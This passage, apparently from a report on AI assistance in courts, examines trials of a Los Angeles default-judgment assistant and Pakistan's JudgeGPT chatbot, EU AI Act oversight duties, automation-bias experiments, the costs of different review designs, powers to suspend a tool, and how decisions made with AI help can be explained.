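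Some students over-relied on the assistant. Worledge and colleagues measured this by counting how often aided students accepted a wrong recommendation in a case that unaided students had judged correctly. There were only a few such cases per requirement, but they occurred across the requirements. Aided students corrected most of the wrong recommendations, and they gained more by accepting correct ones than they lost through over-reliance. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they can't simply have been accepting everything it recommended. On consistency, they did slightly worse than the assistant (91% against 93%).

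To test for bias, the researchers took 155 cases and replaced the defendants' names with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men. They ran each case eight times, once for each group. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring about names, but addresses and spending records can also indicate someone's background, and the researchers haven't tested those yet. They tested the assistant without a reviewer, so they didn't measure whether people trust its warnings equally for every defendant.

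The students were new to the work, whereas staff have often handled hundreds of these files. Experience might help staff spot a bad recommendation, or it might make them impatient with the citations. A four-hour session also can't show whether people check less carefully after months in which the assistant is nearly always right, as one would expect.

### Thirty thousand requests at four minutes each

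At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours of staff time a year, about one full-time job. The students who prepared the answer key averaged 14.1 minutes per case. Reviewing every request at their pace would take 7,050 hours, about three and a half times as many.

The assistant doesn't close that gap. If it cut the 14.1 minutes by a quarter, careful review would still take about 5,200 hours a year. The trial's own timings give lower totals. Students using the assistant took 37 seconds for each of seven requirements, or about 4.3 minutes per case, which would add up to about 2,100 hours a year. Students without it took about 5.8 minutes per case, or 2,900 hours a year. These figures are rough because they count only time spent on the seven requirements, and staff also check other points.

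On these numbers, the court would get more accurate review for roughly what it spends now, but it would not save on staff. If managers allowed only three minutes per file because the tool is faster, the court would probably lose much of the accuracy, since reviewers would save time by not opening the citations.

A court could instead use the assistant to decide which files staff review in full. If it flags three files in ten, and staff spend the full 14.1 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the rest, the total is about 2,800 hours. But staff would spend only two minutes on a defective file that the assistant failed to flag, so they would also have to review a random sample of unflagged files in full.

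### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts hold most of a backlog of 2.26 million cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot that the three researchers built with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the chatbot uses a keyword search to pick ten passages from about 129,000 judgments and statutes and adds them to the question. Footnotes in the answer link to those passages. The researchers instructed the model to cite only cases it had received, but the paper doesn't describe a separate program for checking quotations like the one in the Los Angeles assistant.

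The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial work;
- 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 got only the general course.

The JudgeGPT course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It covered legal research, summarising and drafting, and included repeated instructions to judges to check answers against the sources.

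The course made a large difference to how much judges used the chatbot. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken it had sent about four times as many prompts as those with the general course (more than 200 each, against fewer than 50). Counting from each judge's own start is fairer than comparing overall totals, which show a wider gap, because most judges in the first group had also had the chatbot for longer.

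Even so, the number of active JudgeGPT users fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Judges may have lost interest, as judges in Virginia did with risk scores, or moved to newer chatbots. In the group without JudgeGPT, 55% said they used generative AI at least weekly. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges were already using, not with work done without AI.

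In the chat logs, an average of 40% of each judge's conversations involved open questions about the law, 17% improving a text, 15% writing a new one and 12% finding sources. Only 4% involved summarising or answering questions about a document. The JudgeGPT course shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from open questions, which its teachers had warned were likely to produce hallucinations.

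In about 18% of conversations, the judge supplied facts and asked the model to choose the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the decision. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked how it should be decided. Quebec's guidelines rule out such requests, and a court that reviews its own logs should look for them.

### Did the courts close more cases?

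Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district court with the median exposure to JudgeGPT closed 6.3% more cases. The random assignment of judges makes this estimate sound more reliable than it is.

Pakistan's published records count closed cases by district and don't identify the judge, so the researchers calculated the share of all judges in each of 118 districts whom they had assigned to the first JudgeGPT course, in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share had a larger increase in closed cases in 2024, compared with 2021 to 2023. They estimate that raising the share from zero to 100% would add 9,239 closed cases a year in a district. At the median share of about 20%, the increase would be 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the 29,201 that an average district closes.

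This comparison doesn't treat the judges without JudgeGPT as a separate group, because their course began in February 2025 and the records end in 2024. It compares districts, and the lottery decided only which volunteers got the chatbot first, not how many judges volunteered in each district. A court with many keen volunteers might have sped up anyway. However, the researchers found that districts with high and low shares had looked similar before the trial and had followed similar trends.

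But 2024 was an unusual year, with closures nationwide rising 50%, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million. The method removes only the part of that rise that all districts shared. If closures rose more in some districts for some other reason, such as a drive to clear old cases, that could easily produce a difference of 6%.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. By the researchers' calculation, each judge with the chatbot closed 38.5 extra cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, users held about 5,000 conversations a month with JudgeGPT. If all 487 judges in the first group closed 38.5 more cases a month, they would have closed about 18,700 extra cases, or nearly four for every conversation. The course may have taught habits that helped judges even when they weren't using the tool, but it seems more likely that the estimate also includes the effect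 of something else.

There are two smaller reasons for caution. A summary table in *Courts of Tomorrow* lists a maximum of 48 for the share of judges with the chatbot, although a share can't exceed one. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, originally included case disposal rates among its outcomes, but a November 2024 revision removed them. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the court records became available only after they had registered the trial.

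They also calculate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent. This assumes that the 6.3% is right and that courts would therefore employ fewer judges, which none has done. The running cost is more useful for a court's budget. It was about $6 a month per active user, excluding the labour of building and maintaining the system.

The trial provides much stronger evidence about training, because the platform recorded every login and judges were randomly assigned to courses. A court that buys a chatbot and gives judges access without training should expect most of them to make little use of it.

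### What appeals and text scores can't detect

A court could close more cases by deciding them badly, so Mehmood and colleagues checked whether appeals rose. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 closed cases, and at median exposure the rate fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000.

These were appeals within the trial courts, heard by a different judge. Appeals to the High Courts can take years, so the researchers couldn't yet count them or the decisions that the higher courts reversed. Delay also distorts the appeal rate. If a court closes 6.3% more cases and the resulting appeals haven't arrived yet, the rate drops from 19.4 to 18.2 even if people are just as likely to appeal. The measured fall was much smaller, so the figures don't rule out a rise in appeals. Many people who wrongly lose never appeal, because they can't afford to or don't know that the judge made a mistake. In Los Angeles,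 most of the people with the strongest grounds to object to a judgment had not responded to the claim.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and its course, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. This difference is suggestive at best, because it wasn't distinguishable from zero in one of the study's statistical tests. Readability and length didn't change measurably. The researchers found no clear change in gender or religious bias, though modest effects in either direction remain possible.

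To check the scoring, two Pakistani lawyers read 90 of the same pairs. They agreed with each other on 73% of the pairs where both had a preference, and with GPT-5-mini on 71%. The model therefore does this task about as well as a lawyer, but the task is only to compare two texts without the case file. A judgment in the English kitchen fitter's case could wrongly state that the customer "accepted that she had no evidence of payment", when she had shown the court the fitter's text message, and still score well because it was clear, well organised and persuasive. Language models are good at producing text with those qualities. Another limitation is that the judges chose which judgments to submit.

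In a better test of drafting, reviewers would use the file and the hearing recording to count findings the evidence doesn't support, unanswered arguments and misstated laws. This is slow, which is presumably why a trial with 1,559 judges didn't do it, but a court could do it for 50 judgments.

### When checking is easier than producing

The two trials measured different things, but both suggest that a language model helps most when a person can check its answer faster than they could produce one. This is the time test from the discussion of choosing tasks. A reviewer may have to leaf through 55 pages to find the date of a last payment, but can confirm it on a highlighted line in seconds. The Los Angeles assistant did best on questions like this. It saved less time on chain of title, where the reviewer still has to work out whether each document connects one owner of the debt to the next.

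The JudgeGPT course in Pakistan steered judges away from asking a chatbot open questions, such as one about limitation periods, because checking the answer requires the same research the chatbot was meant to save. Bounded requests are easier to check, since a judge who asks for better grammar in a paragraph, for example, can compare the result with the original. The trial didn't measure whether answers to bounded requests were more accurate, so the principle rests here on the course's design and is plausible but untested.

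It is unclear how much summaries help, although the JudgeGPT course treated them as a valuable and low-risk use. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

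It is also harder to check the assistant's report that evidence is missing than its report that a requirement is met. The assistant points to a passage when a requirement is met, but the reviewer can confirm that evidence is missing only by searching the file. The few chain-of-title defects in the trial fit this concern, since both aided and unaided students caught only three of six. A court designing such a tool could have it list the pages it searched and look separately for evidence that contradicts its recommendation.

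### Trials with newer tools

GPT-4.1 and the other models in these trials are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes reading a file, so an updated assistant might well beat the accuracy figures above. How people would use it is harder to predict. If the assistant were wrong once in 200 recommendations instead of once in 15, reviewers would have much less reason to open the citations and might miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

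The study most likely to answer this is a year-long one that Worledge and colleagues plan to run with court staff in Los Angeles. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding in August 2026 to pilot and evaluate the Default Assistant in the court itself, but reported no results. A year would be long enough to see whether staff come to trust the assistant too much. It would also test how well the assistant works when the law changes. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and somebody has to rewrite the assistant's questions and retest them after every such change.

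Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026) reported in March that the same court was also piloting software from a company called Learned Hand to help judges with their caseloads. According to LAist, the judges who lead the criminal branch presented it to colleagues that month, while Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, said he didn't want to risk an AI error in a criminal case, where a person's liberty is at stake. The Default Assistant's results don't address his concern, because they come from applying a written checklist to uncontested debts.

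Serious defects, such as barred claims, are too rare for a court running its own test to wait for them to occur. The court would need about 340 reviews of barred claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 82% in the share that reviewers catch. If 4% of requests contain such claims, that means roughly 8,500 requests per group, and someone would have to read all 17,000 files carefully to identify the defective ones. At 14.1 minutes each, the reading alone would take about 4,000 hours.

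Starting with closed files takes much less work. Three readers can audit 188 of them in about 130 hours, at the pace of the Los Angeles annotators. The court can then mix the defective files into its reviewers' ordinary work without identifying them, and have several people review each one. Some should be files on which the assistant is known to be wrong, because only those reveal whether reviewers rely on it too much. The court should repeat the test after six months.

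## Making human oversight effective

The Los Angeles students each had twelve files to review, while a court's own reviewers may have forty to finish by the evening. Nearly all the rules described so far require a person to review the output, but few address whether anyone can do that properly with such a workload.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly covers how providers design high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. The court's overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to reject the output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify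 measures for the court to carry out. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, so a court that wants two reviewers must arrange that itself.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A court must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. The court must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. In a court as slow as England's, where the median small claim takes 41 weeks to reach trial, a log from the filing stage could be deleted before the hearing.

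These duties start in December 2027 for court systems. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, still lists the 2030 deadline for certain public-sector systems.

Neither article specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to help people stay aware of the bias, but the court, as deployer, controls the caseload and deadlines that make it worse. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit the human oversight requirement. For example, it is harder to confirm that a tired clerk would press a stop button than to confirm that the button works.

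### Five conditions a court can check

A reviewer needs the authority to depart from the tool's output without asking permission. The court can ask reviewers for recent cases in which they did so and find out what happened next. If nobody can remember rejecting an output, the tool may be good, but the court should then test whether reviewers feel free to reject one.

A court can calculate whether it has budgeted enough time for oversight. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking 10,000 files takes 1,000 hours, so a court that has budgeted 400 hours can properly check only 4,000 of them. More time doesn't guarantee better checking, however. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases and was not more frequent under time pressure. There may have been too few such cases to detect a difference, and time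 pressure may have made the errors more severe.

The court can check reviewers' competence by having them work through twenty closed files without the tool. Someone who can't do the task alone is unlikely to notice when software does it badly. The court needs to repeat the test because people lose skills they no longer practise, and a clerk who joined after the tool was introduced may never have learned them.

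The reviewer also needs the complete underlying file on the same screen as the output. Extracts aren't enough, because the tool selected them. In the kitchen fitter's claim, the judge should be able to click on a quotation to open the full text message exchange and read beyond the part the tool selected.

Finally, overriding must carry no penalty. Few courts would discipline a judge for rejecting a recommendation, but overriding one can still take more work than accepting it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official can confirm its rating with one button, but a second person must validate any change. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The second person may well prevent some foolish changes, but the requirement also makes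 agreeing quicker. A fairer rule would require a second person to validate a random selection of all decisions, whether or not the official agreed with the tool.

### What happens when people see a wrong answer first

Agudo and colleagues based two experiments on how RisCanvi presents its ratings, using invented criminal cases. In the first, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The statements in each case all pointed the same way. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

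Half the participants saw the AI's answer, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the answer off the screen. The other half gave their own judgment first.

| Share who were right | Saw the AI's answer first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 37% | 66% |
| Decision with the AI's wrong answer on screen | 34% | 43% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 63% | 35% |

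In the case where the AI was wrong, people who judged first did much better initially, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw its answer. Of the 74 people in this group, 49 were right on their own, and only 32 (43%) were right after seeing the AI's answer. In the other group, 34% were right, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong answer and 58 gave the right one, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". The wrong answer seems to have left many people unsure rather than persuaded. Those 67 would count as overrides in a court's records, although none of them reached the right result. A judge could easily split the difference on the worktop in the same way, but not on whether the fitter's customer paid the £600.

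The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three cases, and participants now gave their judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer rated guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the answer first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Judging first made no significant difference when the AI was right, so the benefit of seeing a correct answer first did not reappear.

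About 30% of each group got all three cases right with the AI's wrong answers on screen. Getting all three right is harder than getting one right, and people answered on the old three-option scale, so the second experiment can't show how much accuracy the people who judged first lost by seeing the AI's answer.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and neither experiment included a group without AI. Judges might resist better, but expertise is not complete protection. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person.

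The experiments support having judges write down a provisional view before they open the tool, but they also suggest that a wrong output can still lead people to change a sound first view for the worse. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person decide first, use AI only for a second opinion, and let a third party settle any disagreement. A court that can't afford a third person could lock the judge's first note and require the judge to justify any later change by citing a document in the file. This safeguard is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

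### Green's case against relying on oversight

If people can be misled in easy cases, requiring a person to decide may do more to protect the tool's reputation than to protect the parties. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. All of them relied on the assumption that people can supervise algorithms, which Green found that most of the research contradicted. People are poor at judging when an output is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice.

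Green also claims that oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools acceptable. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have examined whether it was good enough. Public opinion may add to the problem. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that adding a human reviewer made algorithmic decisions seem fairer even when the reviewer did very little.

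Oversight also shifts blame toward the people closest to the decision. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software, and the department disciplined the officers. The people who had bought the system and decided how to use it were further from the arrest. A judge who signs a wrong draft after ninety seconds could be blamed in the same way as those officers, even if someone else set the workload that allowed no more time.

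*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that the research is mixed and tries to identify the conditions under which oversight succeeds. Some studies report successes. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Angelova and colleagues found that one in ten of the bail judges they studied beat the algorithm, and the aided students in Los Angeles were more accurate than the unaided ones.

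Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which judges cannot confirm or refute from the case file. The criticism therefore seems strongest against bail scores and opinions about who is telling the truth, and weakest against tools that locate evidence.

But the replies don't justify the usual policy of requiring a human reviewer and assuming that the oversight works. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green wants it to show that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green adds that even perfect supervision can't justify a tool whose purpose is unjust, an objection that experiments on reviewers can't resolve.

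### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose a tool checks 10,000 uncontested debt files a year and gets 8% of them wrong, which is 800 errors. A reviewer looks at every file, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct outputs. That leaves 320 missed errors and creates 184 new ones, for a total of 504. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors and still reverses 2% of the correct outputs, 720 errors remain and 184 are added, for a total of 904. That is more than the 800 errors the court would have made by accepting every output.

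Review reduces the number of errors only when c × e > w × (1 − e), where e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly reverses. With this tool and a w of 2%, the reviewer has to catch more than 23% of the errors for review to reduce their number.

Reviewers can fall short of that threshold. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If the court's reviewers objected at the same rates and reversed every output they objected to, they would leave 448 errors in place and introduce 920 new ones.

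The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its results. If a tool were wrong in 100 of 10,000 files, a reviewer who corrected every error but also reversed 2% of the correct outputs would introduce 198 new errors. Green similarly argues that too much human involvement can lower the quality of decisions when the tool is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion.

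These calculations count all errors equally, but a court shouldn't. A wrong reversal in a debt file may only mean that the company has to correct its papers and apply again, while a missed error can mean a judgment against someone who owes nothing. The weaker reviewer prevents 80 errors and creates 184, so the review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong reversal.

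### What different designs cost

The table applies the 60% and 2% rates to several ways of organising review. An ordinary check takes six minutes and a careful reading takes 15. For simplicity, the careful reading is assumed to be always right. The flags mark 1,500 files, which include 560 of the 800 errors.

| Design | Hours a year | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 800 |
| One reviewer checks every file | 1,000 | 504 |
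| Two reviewers, and either can reverse the output | 2,000 | 492 |
| Two reviewers, with a careful reader to settle disagreements | 2,186 | 132 |
| Careful reading of a random 500 files | 125 | 760 |
| One reviewer checks only the flagged files | 150 | 483 |

Adding a second reviewer achieves almost nothing if either reviewer can reverse the output, because the two create nearly as many additional errors as they catch. The benefit comes from having someone settle their disagreements, which arise in about 745 files. This result assumes that the reviewers miss different errors, but they will probably miss some of the same ones if both see the AI's recommendation. At least one should therefore work without seeing it.

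Software could do some of the second checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review drafts containing planted wrong figures. The model caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one source, 48% when it could look up three, and all of them when it could look up nine. But a wrong figure is easy to check once the reviewer finds the source, and two models may well share weaknesses on harder questions.

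Reviewing only the flagged files leaves slightly fewer errors than reviewing every file, because the reviewer has fewer chances to reverse a correct output, and it takes about a seventh of the effort. However, nobody reviews the 240 errors that the flags miss. If the flags caught 240 errors instead of 560, about 681 wrong results would remain, and reviewers could not detect the difference from the flagged files.

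*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food assistance programme, found the same weakness. When reviewers checked only the cases the AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI flagged. Adding ordinary review raised this to between 25 and 27. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, checking only flagged cases missed some kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

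Checking a random sample of files corrects very few errors, but it shows how common they are. Carefully reading 500 files would measure an error rate of 8% to within about 2.4 percentage points. The sample would also include files that had no flag.

Having the judge decide first doesn't fit in the table, because it changes what the tool is for. Deciding 10,000 files without help takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, so the tool saves no time and can only catch the judge's mistakes. Deciding first makes little sense for routine files, but in a disputed case like the fitter's, the judge has to read the evidence and hear the witnesses anyway, so it adds only a few minutes to write down a finding.

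A tool can also show evidence without recommending anything. The reviewer then has no answer to defer to and may still save time, as the law students with highlighted complaints did. The court loses some speed on easy files, where a correct recommendation would have been enough. The reviewer still needs another way to search the file.

Oversight of disputed cases probably works best when the judge decides first and the tool only locates evidence. For large numbers of uncontested files, a court can review the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. Two independent reviewers and a third to settle disagreements are worth paying for when an error would be serious and hard to reverse.

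### Measuring oversight in service

These comparisons depend on c and w, which a court can't look up and which will change as people get used to the tool. The court can estimate c by planting errors. To do this, it can keep mixing closed files into the ordinary work, as it did when it tested the tool, but with a wrong output attached to each. Reviewers should know that the court does this, but not which files it has chosen. The system must also stop any order in a planted file from going out.

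Planting 100 errors in 10,000 files would measure a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. Planting many more would make errors noticeably more common, which might lead people to pay more attention than usual. The planted errors should be similar in size to the tool's real ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so a test made up of large errors would overstate the usual catch rate. The errors should also favour each side equally often, since Goulas and colleagues found the extra deference when the score was too harsh.

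The court should judge oversight by the final result, not by whether the reviewer noticed a problem. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a wrong AI rating but left their own unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

This method suits clerks who check forms. A court can't add an invented hearing to a judge's list, but judges can work through closed files at a training day. They will probably be more alert there than in an ordinary week.

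In blind re-decision, a qualified person decides a random sample of real, finished cases again without seeing the tool's output or the first result. A third person settles any differences. The court then compares the tool's output with the final order in each file and counts the errors that the original reviewer corrected and those the reviewer introduced by changing correct outputs. In 500 files, the stronger reviewer in the example would correct about 24 errors and introduce about nine, while the weaker one would correct four and also introduce nine. If reviewers regularly introduce more errors than they correct, the court should change the review or stop it, unless missed errors do much more harm than introduced ones.

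Time per file is easier to collect, but it can only show that a file was not read. A reviewer who closes a 55-page file in 20 seconds has not read it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have read it closely or been doing something else. Logs of which pages reviewers opened are more informative, especially if the share of pages opened falls from month to month.

Override rates are the easiest figure to produce and to misread, because judges with the same rate can have very different results. Suppose three judges each handle 1,000 similar files, and the tool is wrong in 80 of each judge's files. The first judge overrides 100 outputs, including all 80 errors, and ends with 20 wrong results. The second also overrides 100, but only eight of them are errors, and ends with 164 wrong results. The third never overrides the tool and ends with 80, which is worse than the first judge but better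 than the second.

A low override rate can mean that the tool is good, that reviewers defer to it, or that rejecting an output is too much trouble. RisCanvi's 3.2% rate suggests deference, since only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend, but this isn't conclusive because that group could still be riskier than other prisoners. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, as it was when bail judges overrode risk scores.

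Green also criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really deciding. Such guidance encourages overrides, which often make decisions worse. If a court set a minimum override rate, judges could meet it by reversing correct outputs.

A judge's override rate becomes useful once the tool's error rate is known from blind re-decision. If the tool errs in 8% of files, a judge who overrides it in 1% catches at most one error in eight, and a judge who overrides it in 20% reverses correct outputs in at least 12% of files. Comparing judges this way requires several hundred similar files for each judge, ideally assigned at random.

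Each judge should receive their own figures privately, while the people responsible for the tool see only the spread across the court.

### Who can suspend the tool

If the tool starts to miss part-payments in one case out of ten, a judge who reviews one file at a time can't see the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs. Systemic oversight looks at results across many cases and changes the software or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the contract. The paper insists that someone must assign these roles explicitly, because oversight doesn't happen on its own.

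In a court, the judge or clerk handles each file. A small group made up of a judge, an experienced staff member and someone who understands the data can review the planted-error results and re-decisions every month. A compliance officer who doesn't report to the project's manager can check the logs, the registration and whether the supplier is meeting its duties. The supplier should provide information to all of them but shouldn't have a vote, because it has an interest in keeping the tool running.

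Green's requirement of democratic approval needs some adapting for courts. Green models it on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the City Council's consent before they use surveillance technology. If elected politicians approved the software judges use, they would gain some influence over the judges. A court could instead publish its justification and test results, invite comments, and have its own rule-making body respond to them publicly and decide whether to approve the software.

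Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The article doesn't say who in a court makes that decision. Any judge should be able to stop using the tool in their own cases, and the court should name one senior judge, with a deputy, who can suspend it for everyone on the same day. Restarting it should require a new test and then the monitoring group's agreement. Before the tool goes live, the court should write down which events trigger suspension, such as a month in which reviewers introduce errors into more files than they correct, or a single judgment against someone the tool confused with another person.

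The power to suspend the tool is of little use if the court can no longer work without it. In the invented example, a court that has cut its staff to the 1,000 hours needed for checking can decide only 4,000 files a year by hand, and the other 6,000 would have to wait. A backlog of that size will tempt whoever decides on suspension to keep a faulty tool running. The court can reduce that pressure by having staff decide some files without the tool every month, which keeps them in practice and can also supply the blind re-decisions.

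## Explaining a decision that AI helped to make

The fitter's customer needs an explanation of her own case, including why she has to pay £900 and whether software contributed to the result. A court can learn how often its tool and its reviewers go wrong by planting errors and deciding files a second time, but those figures don't explain her result. The explanation she needs will also differ from the one the judge needed before deciding the case.

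### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The judge needs an explanation before deciding, to check the tool's output. If the tool reports that the customer withdrew £600, the best explanation is a link to the line on the bank statement. Even an accurate account of how the search ranks passages would be no use for checking the withdrawal.

A party needs to be able to tell from the explanation whether there is anything to contest, such as a wrong entry in the record, a factor the law doesn't allow or an argument nobody answered. Many parties have no lawyer, so the explanation has to make sense to someone who has never read one before.

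An appeal court has to know whether the judge applied the right law and had evidence for the findings. The software matters on appeal only if it may have caused a mistake in the law or the findings, for example if it added a finding to a draft and the judge didn't notice.

Members of the public can't check an individual decision and shouldn't see most of the file. To decide whether the court deserves their trust, they need the tool's test results, its error rates and a list of what it is allowed to do. Explaining one defendant's score to him gives the public almost no further help in deciding this.

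Computer scientists distinguish global explanations, which describe how a program works in general, from local explanations, which account for a single result. The public mostly needs global explanations, but the parties to a case mostly need local ones. Even a forty-page description of a tool's design does not tell the parties why the tool produced the result in their case.

### The duty to give reasons

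The European Court of Human Rights treats giving reasons for a judgment as part of a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although the article doesn't mention reasons. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction argued that the landlord had sued too late. A Spanish appeal court ordered the eviction without addressing that argument. The European court found a violation because the argument would have decided the case if it had succeeded.

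Judges don't have to answer every point the parties raise. How much they must write depends on the kind of decision, and an appeal court can sometimes simply adopt the lower court's reasons. In the fitter's case, the judge has to address the cash payment and the worktop, but can ignore a complaint that the fitter was rude on the phone.

Suppose a tool had recommended £1,500 and the court could give a complete and true account of how the tool arrived at that figure. The account still could not replace judicial reasons. It was finished before the hearing began, so it can't include a response to what the customer said there about the envelope of cash. It also describes what caused the number, which gives an appeal court little to review. An appeal judge can rule that the law never required a receipt, but can't make a comparable ruling about a weight of 0.4 in the tool's calculation.

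Written reasons also protect the parties less than they appear to. The Convention's duty to give reasons is largely formal. The judgment must contain reasons that address the main arguments, but the Strasbourg court doesn't normally ask whether those were the judge's actual motives. Legal scholars also disagree about whether judges must be candid about their motives. A judge could therefore adopt a software recommendation, have a language model write a justification in seconds, and issue a judgment that complies with Article 6 on its face. The parties would not know that software had suggested the outcome. That possibility is the best argument for explaining the software's role as well as the decision.

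### A score that anyone can recalculate

A published points score is the easiest kind of tool to explain. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the risk score that judges used in the Wisconsin trial, is of this kind. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for missing court, which the PSA calls failure to appear:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
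| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 |

The total converts to a score from 1 to 6. No points gives a score of 1, one point gives 2, two points give 3, three or four give 4, five or six give 5, and seven give 6. A missed hearing counts only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar, so a defendant can also contest whether a missed hearing should count.

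Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. His record shows a pending charge, one conviction for a minor offence and one hearing missed last year. These add 1, 1 and 2 points, and the total of 4 points gives a score of 4. His lawyer then discovers that the prosecutor had dropped the pending charge a week before the arrest. Without it he has 3 points, which still gives a score of 4. If the missed hearing had been the mistake instead, he would have 2 points and a score of 3.

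The PSA also scores the risk of a new arrest, and a pending charge adds three points to that total. On the original record, the man has three points for the charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. These five points give him a score of 4. Without the charge, he has two points and a score of 2. The correction lowers this score by two levels but doesn't change the other one, so a lawyer who checked only the other score would have missed the effect. The correction could well change the release conditions that the local policy attaches to his scores.

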